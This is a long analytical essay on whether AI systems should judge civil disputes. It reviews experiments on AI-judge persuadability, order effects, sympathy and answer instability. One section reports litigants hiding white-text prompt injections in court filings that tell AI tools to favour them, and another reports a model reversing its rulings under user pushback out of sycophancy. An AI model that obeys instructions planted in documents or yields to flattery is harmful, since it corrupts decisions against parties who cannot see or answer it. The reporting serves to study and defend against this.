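In one version of human involvement, the AI rejected some applicants first and the human decided only among the rest. A qualified applicant whom the AI wrongly rejected would never reach the human. Respondents still valued this version at 26 points, compared with 29 for a human who decided after receiving the AI's suggestions. If they mainly wanted a human so they could make their case to one, the difference should probably have been larger. But perhaps few of them considered that the AI could reject them before a human saw their case.

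Hiring differs from litigation because a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere and there is no opposing party who can also appeal. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals took no time or money. A court appeal takes both, and the bakery might have to defend its victory on appeal.

### Contracts and custody

The camera study found no clear difference between kinds of case, but it compared only three. Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, gave Japanese participants 46 one-sentence disputes and asked whether a human or an AI should decide each one. The first study had 1,384 participants, who answered on a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 4 (definitely human). The second, in December 2024, had 596 and added a neutral option, making it a five-point scale. Some of its civil disputes are close to the oven case:

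| Dispute | First study (midpoint 2.5) | Second study (midpoint 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goods bought online never arrived | 2.54 | 2.31 |
| Failure to fulfil a contract | 2.64 | 2.43 |
| Defects in a new house | 2.69 | 2.45 |
| Goods bought in person were worse than described | 2.77 | 2.70 |
| Unlawful dismissal | 2.80 | 2.71 |
| Child custody in a divorce | 3.00 | 3.24 |

Participants were most willing to accept AI in disputes about rules and institutions, and least willing in disputes about families and violence. In both studies, people wanted a human more for the purchase made in person, which is the bakery's situation, than for the undelivered online order. The one-sentence descriptions don't show why. Perhaps a purchase in person makes people think of two people who remember a conversation differently, while a missing parcel can be checked against records.

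Fujita and Watamura conclude that people leaned towards humans even in institutional disputes, but only their first study supports this. These disputes averaged 2.65 in that study, above the scale's midpoint of 2.5. They averaged 2.67 in the second study, which the paper also compares with 2.5. But the second study used a five-point scale, whose midpoint is 3, so its participants leaned towards AI. For an ordinary contract claim, this result is evidence against a general preference for human judges, at least in Japan.

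The change between the two studies isn't strong evidence, because the researchers excluded 67% of the second study's recruits for failing attention or comprehension questions, and those who remained were older and more often women. The new scale, the added instructions and the later date could also have contributed to the change. Acceptance depended more on the participant than on the kind of dispute. Those who favoured AI more than others did for institutional disputes mostly did so for personal ones too, and expectations about what AI can do were the strongest predictor of acceptance.

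### Human review of an AI recommendation

Most courts that use AI keep a human in charge, so the more practical comparison may be between a judge deciding alone and a judge assisted by AI. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested arbitration, bail and sentencing again in two experiments with 7,651 participants. As before, participants rated algorithms deciding alone as less fair than humans, but the gap disappeared when a human considered an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision.

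The gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges disappeared even when the human judge's review was brief, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar announcement for the study, which compared brief and thorough review. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found a similar overall pattern with 264 participants, who rated AI judges as less fair than human judges and mixed human-AI decisions as about as fair as human ones.

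The 2026 follow-up warns of "human-washing", where nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. The finding also fits poorly with the idea that people want a human they can persuade, since a judge who glances at a recommendation and signs it has hardly considered anyone's arguments. Participants may have assumed that the judge would look more closely if something seemed wrong. The bakery's lawyer would want to know whether that was true, which fairness ratings don't show.

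## The Suttle and Lillis experiment on how far arguments sway AI judges

Karnow concluded that persuasion works only on humans. In 2026 the legal scholar Oisin Suttle and the computer scientist David Lillis tested a similar claim. They had language models decide the same cases many times, with better or worse advocates on each side.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) start from a dilemma in legal theory. A hearing is pointless if nothing the parties say can change the judge's mind. But the judge also has to reach her own view, and if she always sides with the more convincing advocate, the result depends on which party could hire that advocate. They quote the philosopher Amalia Amaya, who wants judges to avoid "floppiness and fleetingness" as well as "rigidity and stubbornness".

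### The cases, the advocates and the judges

Suttle and Lillis wanted legal questions on which argument could plausibly make a difference, so they used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. They reasoned that if competent judges disagree, neither answer is plainly wrong. Five appeals came from US federal appeals courts, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. The summaries of the American cases came from a dataset by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, and an OpenAI model wrote the others in the same format.

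The summaries treat the facts as settled. The oven case would resemble these appeals only after a judge had found that the salesman promised the oven could run all week. The remaining question would be whether his words bound the seller.

Suttle and Lillis used four language models as advocates: GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. They chose these models because early trials suggested that some were more persuasive than others. For each argument, a model had up to 300 words to make the strongest honest case for a given party. Each model wrote five arguments for each side of each case from the facts and the legal question alone, and five more after also seeing a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. This produced 300 arguments per model and 1,200 in total.

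The 20 AI judges were ten pairs of models or settings, and the two in each pair differed mainly in how much they reasoned before answering. Some were large commercial systems. Others were small models or "open-weight" ones, which a court could download and run on its own computers.

In each trial, the software picked a case at random and drew one argument for each party, each from a different advocate. It put the arguments in random order and gave them to the judge with the facts and the legal question. The judge had to reason step by step and name the winner on the last line. Suttle and Lillis ran 24,000 trials and discarded 35 in which the winner was unclear. They noticed that the name on the last line occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it, but they still counted the name.

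Random assignment gives each advocate the stronger side of a case about as often as the weaker side. If the judge ignored the arguments, each advocate would therefore win about half the time, so any large departure from half must come from what the advocates wrote.

### Measuring persuadability

For a given judge and a given pair of advocates, the measure is

*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, *p*₂ is 50/200, or 0.25. The measure runs from 0, when the two advocates do equally well, to 0.5, when one of them always wins. Adding 0.5 gives the more successful advocate's win rate.

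A 75% win rate for the better advocate can mean that the choice of advocate decides half of all cases. Suppose that some cases go to the same party whoever argues them, and the rest go to whichever party has the better advocate. The better advocate wins half of the first group and all of the second, so to win 75% overall, the second group must make up half of all cases. In this simplified model, doubling *p*₂ gives the share of cases that the choice of advocate decides.

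All 20 judges were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Averaged over the six pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge (though the highest average score in the paper's results works out to 70%). When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% of the time before the least affected judge and just over 90% before the most affected, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By the doubling rule, the choice of advocate decided about a quarter of the cases before the least affected judge and about four-fifths before the DeepSeek model.

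The lowest averages partly reflect luck. The formula ignores which advocate is ahead, so chance differences always raise the score instead of cancelling out. With roughly 100 trials for each pair, a judge that tossed a coin would average about 0.04, and the lowest average in the study was 0.08.

Even so, Karnow's claim no longer describes how these systems behave, since a more convincing brief does change the result. But the experiment can't show whether the change is usually for the better, because these cases have no agreed right answer.

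### Two explanations for a low score

A judge can score low because it forms its own view of the law and sticks to it, or because it cannot tell good arguments from bad ones and picks a winner more or less at random. The score does not distinguish between these judges, although the second is useless.

Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests that help distinguish between these. In one, they asked each judge to decide without any arguments, then showed it a single argument for the side it had rejected, written by GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate. A judge with a considered view should usually keep it. In the other, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, the least persuasive advocate. The table gives the results for seven of the judges. Its main results come from the trials in which the advocates had not seen the real lawyers'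 arguments.

| AI judge | Stronger advocate wins, on average | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Judge changes its answer after one opposing argument | Winner changes when the order is reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 11% | 18% |
| DeepSeek, no reasoning mode | 69% | 90% | 76% | 16% |
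| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 70% | 82% | 93% | 26% |
| Magistral Small, reasoning | 61% | 72% | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 82% | 58% |

(Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the two later tests, so its last two figures are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

GPT-5-nano gave up its original answer 82% of the time after reading one opposing argument, and reversing the order of the arguments changed its verdict about as often as tossing a coin would. Its low score in the first two columns makes it look like the most independent judge, but probably means it couldn't compare the arguments. The three large commercial models in the top rows have nearly the same average scores, but they mostly kept their views when they heard only the other side. Suttle and Lillis think independent judgment is the better explanation for these models' scores.

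The results for individual cases fit this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly favoured one party in 13 of the 15 cases, whoever was arguing, while GPT-5-nano did so in only eight. Claude's preference matched the real court's decision in just six of those 13 cases. That is not alarming, given that the real judges disagreed among themselves, but it shows that a model can consistently favour one party and still differ from the court.

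Claude's figure of 11% also depends on how the experimenters presented the argument. When the conversation included Claude's earlier decision and a user then argued against it, Claude changed its answer 55% of the time. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, in which models trained to be helpful tend to agree with the user. The main experiment largely avoids this problem because the two parties want opposite things. The problem might return if a court let an AI judge announce a tentative ruling and then hear objections from the losing party.

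### Who goes first

The order of the arguments should make no legal difference, but reversing it changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on which of the 20 AI judges decided them. Some judges also favoured one position. Mistral Small, for example, found for the party listed first only 35% of the time. Randomising the order would make such a judge fair on average, but the party listed first in any given trial would still be at a disadvantage.

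Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some of these changes may have nothing to do with order. Suttle and Lillis respond that the judges were fairly consistent when they decided without any arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, gave its most common answer in a case 92% of the time.

This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of order. A reversal test compares two answers, and either could be the unusual one. If a judge gives its usual answer 92% of the time, two answers to the same question will differ between 8% and 15% of the time, depending on how the unusual answers are spread across cases. Gemini's 11% is within that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two of its answers should differ at most 6% of the time, but they differed 18% of the time. The evidence for an order effect is therefore good for Claude and weak for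 Gemini. Repeating each trial with the same arguments in the same order would have shown whether order had an effect.

Whichever explanation is right, the losing party has a legitimate complaint. A court could partly address it by having the AI judge decide every case in both orders and sending the case to a human judge if the results differ. The same check wouldn't work on a human judge, who would remember the first hearing during the second.

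### Legal content and writing style

It matters a great deal whether the judges were responding to new information or to the same points in smoother prose. An advocate who finds a precedent the judge had not considered may improve the decision.

One way to separate the two is to give an advocate better material. Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o argue against itself before four different judges, when only one version had seen the real lawyers' arguments. They then did the same with GPT-5.1. The better-informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. GPT-4o gained more than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if the weaker advocate had been missing good points.

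Content therefore seems to have some effect, but only one of the eight differences was statistically significant on its own. The paper puts the chance of all eight favoring the extra material by luck at 0.4%. That figure assumes the comparisons are independent, though they share the same 15 cases and only two advocates. The gains are also fairly small, given that the extra material included arguments that had convinced real appellate judges. Perhaps the advocates had already come up with most of those arguments.

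The judges were also less persuadable in Irish cases than in American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Suttle and Lillis treat this as a further sign that content matters, assuming that language models have learned more American law and so have more legal substance to work with. I would give this result little weight. There were only five cases per country, and they also explain why having learned less of a country's law might make a model easier to persuade, so they could have explained the opposite result too.

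They then asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case, and say which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs. Cohen's kappa was 0.116, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Like the AI judges, both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall. But neither ranked GPT-4o's arguments last, although the AI judges consistently found them the least persuasive.

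Suttle and Lillis use a "stronger advocate" as a stand-in for better arguments, but they rank advocates by which ones the AI judges preferred. If trained people barely agree on which argument is better, some of the measured persuadability may reflect a preference that AI judges share and lawyers don't. Two graduates are too few to settle this, and neither was a judge.

Some of these preferences vary between models. The advocate who made more separate points won 43% of the time before Gemini 3 Pro with less reasoning and 59% of the time before the smaller Qwen model in its reasoning mode. The counts of points are rough, since a language model produced them and two human annotators had agreed on the number in only one of 50 samples. Still, a lawyer who knew which model was deciding could cut or pad her brief to suit it without making her case any better.

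### The missing human judges

Nobody has run the same experiment on human judges, so it is unknown whether the AI judges are more persuadable than the people they might replace. Suttle acknowledges this in *Judge Dread?* (2026), a later article for Irish solicitors, and says that finding out would mean experimenting on judges.

The study can't support the Legal Futures headline *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*. According to the paper, there is no known correct amount of persuadability, and whether these levels are excessive is a political question. Suttle did, however, tell Legal Futures that advocates should not affect outcomes to this extent.

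Human judges might also score high on these cases, which Suttle and Lillis chose because judges had disagreed about them. When a case is finely balanced, a modest difference between two arguments can reasonably decide it. Most civil claims are probably less balanced, so the advocates should matter less in them, but the experiment didn't measure how much less.

The experiment also left out checks that reduce the effect of a clever brief in court. The AI judges read at most 300 words from each side and could not question the advocates or look up the law. A human judge who doubts a point can do both. An AI judge in actual use might be able to as well, so this is more a limitation of the experiment than a difference between humans and machines.

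All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released better ones. When they heard only one side, the large models in the study kept their own views more often than the small ones, so newer AI judges may be harder to sway. But newer advocates are presumably more persuasive too. Since *p*₂ depends on both the judge and the gap between the advocates, it is hard to guess whether the figures would rise or fall. A court considering buying such a system would do better to run the test on that system. Legal Futures reports that the researchers want any evaluation of a legal decision tool to measure and disclose persuadability.

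### Who benefits

A good advocate makes more difference when the judge is easier to persuade. Suttle worries that this favours people who can afford the best advocates, whether human or AI. AI judges would at best reproduce an inequality that courts already have, and they would worsen it if they turned out to be more persuadable than human judges.

If the legal question in the oven case were as evenly balanced as the ones in the experiment, and the seller used the strongest advocate while the bakery used the weakest, the bakery would win about 28% of the time with GPT-5.1 with more reasoning as the judge, and 10% of the time with the DeepSeek model. Matching the seller's advocate would raise either figure to 50%. On a $40,000 claim, that improvement is worth about $9,000 before GPT-5.1 and about $16,000 before DeepSeek. Both sides would therefore have good reason to spend heavily on advocacy,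 and the seller, which probably sells many ovens, could spread the cost of learning which arguments sway the AI judge over many disputes.

If every litigant had access to a good AI advocate, the gap between rich and poor parties might shrink, even before a very persuadable judge. The strongest and weakest advocates in the study were both OpenAI models, released about 18 months apart, and using the newer one costs far less than hiring a better lawyer. The advantage of having the stronger advocate was usually smallest between Claude and Gemini, which were about equally persuasive. Access to AI advocates would help less if the richer party could keep buying something better, or if the poorer party didn't know that her model was out of date.

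Persuasive writing can still sway an AI model, and through it the outcome, when a human judge decides the case. The British government plans to give Crown Court judges, who try serious crimes, AI assistants for research and case analysis. Suttle told Legal Futures that a model doing this work shapes the judge's decision without making it, especially when the judge is short of time. In a civil case, an assistant swayed by the better-written brief could give the judge a biased summary, and the judge might not realize it.

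### A hidden instruction in a court filing

A litigant may also try to influence an AI system without arguing. In August 2026, a Connecticut court sanctioned a man representing himself in a civil case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. According to Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*, he had put tiny white text on a white background in his filings, telling any AI system that analysed them to favour his position. This technique, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives both its own instructions and the document as text, and may follow an instruction in the document that it should only read.

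Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the court as saying it found the hidden text while reviewing the plaintiff's recent filings. Irish Legal News' *And finally… joke's on you* adds that the attempt had no effect because Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings. It also reports that the plaintiff kept hiding messages in his filings after the judge warned him about sanctions. The judge took away his right to file electronically.

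A hidden instruction is worse than a slick brief because the other side can't see it or answer it. Suttle and Lillis's advocates may have won partly through style, but the opposing party could at least have read what they wrote and replied. If the bakery's lawyer can't see what the seller has told the AI judge, her right to argue does her little good.

Besides the Connecticut case, Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a Brazilian court that fined two lawyers for hiding white text in a petition to manipulate the court's AI tools. The Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel, in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, had warned that hidden instructions could bias an AI summary of a brief that looks normal to the judge. AI-assisted decisions are therefore vulnerable too, because the judge sees only the visible page while the software processes all the text in the file. Courts could block this trick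 by giving the software only an image of the page as a person would see it, although an instruction in visible text would still get through.

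## The Posner and Saran experiments on sympathy and legal rules

A party can also win a judge over by being likeable. To test whether this works on a language model, Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that two other legal scholars, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, had given to American federal judges.

### The war crimes appeal

The case is criminal, but it raises only a question of legal interpretation, as many civil appeals do. During the Bosnian war, the army chief of a neighbouring country sent weapons, fuel and salaried officers to an armed group that he knew was killing civilians. A trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes. Both sides agree that he didn't aim his help specifically at the crimes, so his guilt depends on whether the law requires such "specific direction" or only knowing and substantial help.

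Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied the defendant and the precedent (the materials are in their *Online Appendix*). Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later joined a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb nationalist who told the trial court he was sorry only that more of Serbia's enemies hadn't died. Neither man's character affects what aiding and abetting means. The file also contained one of two earlier decisions by the same appeals court. One rejected specific direction as a requirement after a long review of the case law. The other mentioned it as a requirement, but only in passing, while explaining a different kind of liability.

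In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 judges just under an hour to decide an appeal. They found that the precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The paper reports that the judges' written reasons never mention the defendant's characteristics, but one judge who upheld Horvat's conviction did refer to his remorse.

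The 45-point gap is probably too high. According to the appendix, seven of the 17 judges who had Horvat's case upheld his conviction, so a 45-point gap implies that 13 of 15 upheld Vuković's. But two of the judges recorded as freeing Horvat wrote reasons for convicting him, and apparently entered the wrong decision. Another said there wasn't enough time to decide, and one left the reasons blank. At least one judge in Vuković's case also made an entry mistake. After correcting these entries and dropping the two non-answers, nine of 15 judges upheld Horvat's conviction and at most 14 of 15 upheld Vuković's, a gap of at most 33 points. If the defendant made no difference, chance would produce a 33-point gap about one time in twelve.

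Spamann and Klöhn then ran the experiment on 91 students at elite American law schools and got the opposite result (*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, 2024). The students' decisions depended on the precedent and not on the defendant.

GPT-4o behaved like the students. According to Norton and Rapoport (2025) in *Cyber-U*, it worked from the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the trial judgment and the statute. Its decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on which defendant was in the case. GPT-4o followed precedent more than 90% of the time, compared with 85% for the students, according to Tech.co's *Study*, a trade-press report.

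Posner and Saran also tried to make the model decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that the model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. It is hard to call the dismissal a mistake, because the facts are irrelevant to this question of law.

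### Did the model follow the law better?

The January 2025 version of the paper says that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did. This is doubtful, because Spamann and Klöhn had deliberately chosen weak precedents. Several judges upheld the conviction despite the decision that mentioned specific direction, and explained that the remark was dicta. Dicta are comments that a court didn't need for its ruling and that don't bind later courts. The judges' argument is an ordinary legal one and arguably the better one. A model that follows whichever precedent is in the file may be giving a passing remark more weight than it deserves.

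The evidence that sympathy sways judges is also weaker than the headline result suggests. In *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) gave the same appeal to 299 judges in seven countries, including 29 of the American judges. The gap between the two defendants was nine points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect of precedent was five or six points and could easily be due to chance. Since these figures include the Americans, the gap among the other judges was presumably smaller.

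Spamann and colleagues cite several other experiments, including Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie's *Heart Versus Head* (2015), which found that judges respond to their feelings about the parties. The effect is probably real in some settings, but the claim that GPT-4o, unlike judges, ignores sympathy rests on a comparison with about 30 people.

### A car accident and two states' laws

The follow-up uses a civil case, which makes it more relevant to the bakery. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges a lawsuit over a car accident. The accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the other way round, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. The choice affected the damages, because one state's law seemed to cap them.

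The experimenters asked half the judges to imagine themselves in Wyoming, where a rule requires courts to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. They asked the rest to imagine themselves in South Dakota, where a standard requires courts to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which is normally the parties' home state if they share one. Rules are supposed to leave judges less discretion than standards do. The experimenters also made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic.

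Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy, which is further reason to doubt the 45-point gap. They also found at best weak evidence that the law affected the result. In a summary published by Lutzi (2023) in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, they add that judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs, and that judges who should have applied the South Dakota standard tended to give the answer the Wyoming rule would have given. In their 2021 draft, they note that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap.

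In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this problem to several language models. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, under both the rule and the standard. Some other models made errors, as the judges had. The judges can't have been right much more than half the time, because the law barely affected their choices, and in a balanced design judges who ignored it entirely would pick the correct one of the two states about half the time.

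The difference is striking, but the test favours the models somewhat. Choice of law is a technical subject that many judges seldom deal with, and the judges had 50 minutes and no law clerks, the young lawyers who normally research such points for them. The original study had also been public for years, so the models may have been trained on a description of it. *Silicon Formalism* counts every departure from the law as an error, while conceding that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion the standard gives her. That explanation doesn't apply to the Wyoming judges, who had a plain rule.

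### Wisdom or favouritism

Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength. They write that human judges can "depart from rules when following them would produce bad outcomes", a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote. They add that GPT-4o decided like the students, and that nobody thinks students are better judges than professionals. Posner made the same point when he asked "Would you want law students to be judges?" in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School reported in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

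The comparison with students is weaker evidence than it seems, because judges' greater skill at tasks such as running a trial and spotting a weak witness doesn't imply that they are better at ignoring a defendant's manners. The rule in the war crimes experiment also wasn't a bad fit for the case. Horvat had helped to kill civilians, as Vuković had, and the main difference was that Horvat was polite about it afterwards. If that is why some judges freed him, they were favouring the likeable party.

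Suppose, in a civil case, that the order form for the bakery's oven says the seller owes nothing unless the buyer reports a defect in writing within ten days. The bakery's owner phoned on the day the oven burned out, then spent a week in hospital, and her letter arrived on day twelve. An AI judge that applies the clause as written would find for the seller. A human judge might accept the phone call as sufficient notice, so the bakery should prefer a human judge and the seller should prefer the AI.

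Now suppose the letter arrived on day nine, but the buyer is a rude property developer and the seller is a family firm that can't survive another refund. The developer has done everything the contract required, and he should prefer the AI because the same soft-hearted judge might rule against him out of sympathy for the seller.

| | Likeable party | Unlikeable party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The rule favours them** | Safe before either | Prefers the AI judge |
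| **The rule is against them** | Prefers the human judge | Little hope before either |

Sellers usually write the order forms, so a decision-maker that strictly enforces every clause will tend to help sellers. How much it helps them depends on the law, which often allows exceptions. For example, a court may hold that the seller waived the ten-day limit if its manager said on the phone that a letter wasn't necessary. An AI judge could apply that doctrine too, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applied a loosely worded standard without difficulty. The owner is worse off before the AI only if her hardship is legally irrelevant and the human judge would have given it weight anyway.

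Even then, a human judge may not help her. Cynthia Norton, the chief bankruptcy judge for western Missouri, says in her conversation with Rapoport that if the law compels a bad result, "I will hold my nose and do it". She might add a footnote asking the higher court to reconsider, and she often warns lawyers that they would do better to settle. She also says that evidence and argument have changed her mind surprisingly often. On her account, a party who wants to persuade her should bring evidence and legal argument rather than a sad story. A language model can also consider evidence and legal argument.

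### Asking the same question again

The problem in *Silicon Formalism* had a clear answer, so its results might make AI judges look more consistent than they are. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme tested harder questions in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025). They drew 500 questions from real cases, each with two parties, a set of facts and competing legal arguments, and asked each model the identical question several times. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all sometimes changed their answer about which party should win.

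They had set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at zero the software should always choose the most probable one. But the calculations can differ very slightly from run to run, for instance in how the computer rounds numbers. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, which may change everything the model writes afterwards.

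Newer models are probably more consistent, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely departed from their usual answers when they decided Suttle and Lillis's cases without arguments, though there were only 15 such cases. Rewording is a separate problem. When the law professor Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions in 2,000 different wordings each, its answers varied with the wording.

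If the AI judge is unstable, the bakery's result depends partly on luck. A losing party would ask the court to run the software again, and if the second run went her way, the other side would ask for a third.

A court could run the model many times and take the majority answer. Suppose the model finds for the bakery in 60% of runs. The bakery would then win a majority of 21 runs about 83% of the time, and a majority of 101 runs about 98% of the time. Repetition makes the answer predictable but no more likely to be right, and it hides how close the model was to deciding the other way. It would be better to tell the parties about the 60–40 split and send such cases to a human judge. Posner would presumably agree, at least about close calls. He said in his lecture that when a case could go either way, he would rather have a human "flip the coin" than a language model, because people could then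 argue about the result.

### One mistake in every case

Consistency matters a lot to parties. Two bakeries with the same contract and the same facts should get the same result, but with human judges they can't count on it. If lawyers can predict the decision, the parties can also settle on roughly the right terms without paying for a trial.

The drawback is that a consistent system repeats its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 buyers have the same ten-day clause, and its correct reading favours them. If human judges misread it 30% of the time, independently of one another, about 300 buyers lose wrongly. Now suppose one AI system decides every case and has a 10% chance of misreading the clause. Each buyer's risk falls from 30% to 10%, so each should prefer the AI. But because the AI reads the clause the same way in every case, either no buyer loses wrongly or all 1,000 do.

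When judges disagree, lawyers notice the conflicting decisions and an appeals court can settle the point. If an AI makes the same mistake against 1,000 buyers, the result looks like settled law. On the other hand, once somebody finds the mistake, a single correction fixes every later case, which is much easier than retraining several hundred judges. In arbitration the mistake could last longer, since courts generally won't set aside an award for an error of law.

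On some questions, it is unclear what would count as a mistake. For example, lawyers have long argued over whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, argues that choosing a language model is now itself a legal judgment, because models differ on such questions. Rizner works for Filevine, a company that sells legal software, but the point is reasonable. A court that bought one model for all its contract cases would be choosing a side, perhaps unknowingly, whereas a litigant today may be assigned a judge who holds either view.

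The system may also change over time. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, reports a warning from the former federal judge Katherine Forrest that a model can drift from the values its designers intended. Even a routine update could cause one bakery to win its suit in March and an identical bakery to lose in June. Lat suggests trying AI judges in minor cases, with both parties' consent and a right of appeal to a human judge. Such appeals would provide the second opinion that a single system lacks, if enough losing parties thought a small claim was worth appealing.

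## Paar's argument that hearing witnesses in a bench trial needs a person

The models in Posner and Saran's experiments were given the facts and only had to apply the law. In a bench trial, the judge must first establish the facts, often by deciding which of two people to believe. In a 2026 article in the NYU Journal of Intellectual Property and Entertainment Law, Paar, a legal scholar at the University of Graz, argues that AI cannot establish facts, or do the rest of a judge's work, in the way the office requires.

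Paar is partly answering Volokh, who wanted to assess AI judges by their opinions alone. Paar argues that a text is a judicial opinion only if its author reached the result by the right method and understood why. This draws on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. A dog that stops at red lights because its owner stops is behaving in accordance with the traffic code but not following it.

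### The premises

Paar divides judging into social skills for finding facts, legal skills for assessing them, and the ability to justify the result. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A judge must find the facts, apply the law to them and justify the outcome.
2. Doing these things counts as judging only if the judge understands what she is doing. Correct output is not enough.
3. Understanding testimony takes experience of the world and of human feelings.
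4. AI systems have no such experience, and more data or computing power will not supply it.
5. AI systems therefore cannot find facts as a judge does, and similar gaps keep them from interpreting law as a judge does.
6. Reasons can only justify a judicial decision if somebody made one, so AI systems cannot give judicial reasons either.

The claim that understanding testimony requires human feelings is at least partly empirical. If it is true, systems without feelings should do noticeably worse than people at working out what witnesses mean and whether to believe them. The demand for understanding is a view about what judging ought to be, so no experiment could refute it. Whether a machine has experiences is a problem for the philosophy of mind.

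Paar makes other empirical claims, such as that AI struggles to interpret a contract in light of industry practice, or to notice when a small fact changes which law applies. Some of the support for these claims is dated. Paar cites a ChatGPT disclaimer about events after 2021, and discusses at length programs that have to infer legal rules from the outcomes of past cases, whereas a language model can read the rule itself. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applied both a rule and a loose standard correctly in the car accident problem. This weakens the claim that AI can't apply the law, though it doesn't prove that the models understood the rule or the standard.

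The point about discretion is harder to test. Sometimes every accepted method of interpretation still leaves several valid answers. Paar says the judge must then choose "from within", whereas an AI system would probably insert the statistically most likely answer or a random one. But a losing party can see only the result and the reasons, not where the choice came from.

Paar's argument may also be circular. Paar denies that the law reserves judging for humans and says that only capabilities matter. But one of those capabilities is emotional understanding, which Paar thinks requires being human, by analogy with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that only a bat can know how being a bat feels. This requirement excludes every non-human. Paar also accepts that societies could redefine the judge's role. The argument therefore shows at most that an AI judge would not be a judge as democracies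 now use the word, which leaves open whether a litigant would be worse off with one.

### Two accounts of one conversation

Suppose the oven case depends on an oral agreement, and the court admits evidence of it. (Courts don't always admit evidence of a term that the written contract leaves out.) The bakery's owner testifies that the salesman agreed in the showroom that the oven could run all week without stopping for cleaning, and that she bought it on that basis. The salesman testifies that he told her to clean it every Sunday and handed her the manual. The day after they spoke, he emailed her that the oven would "keep up with your seven-day week". A delivery note shows that the manual arrived with the oven, three weeks later.

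In an American court the lawyers ask most of the questions, but the judge can ask her own. She asks the salesman what he meant by "keep up with", and he says he meant the oven's capacity. She asks why he mentioned a seven-day week to someone he had just told to close the oven on Sundays. He pauses, then says he sends every customer the same email. She asks whether he has another copy, and he doesn't.

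She then compares both accounts with the documents and considers what each witness stands to gain and how each came across. Finally, she decides whether the owner's version is more likely than not true and writes a finding. The table shows what an AI system could at least attempt from only a record of the trial.

| Step | From a transcript | From a video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify what the parties dispute | Yes | Yes |
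| Compare the accounts with the email and delivery note | Yes | Yes |
| Look for contradictions and motives | Yes | Yes |
| Consider pauses and tone of voice | Only if the transcript notes them | Yes, with doubtful accuracy |
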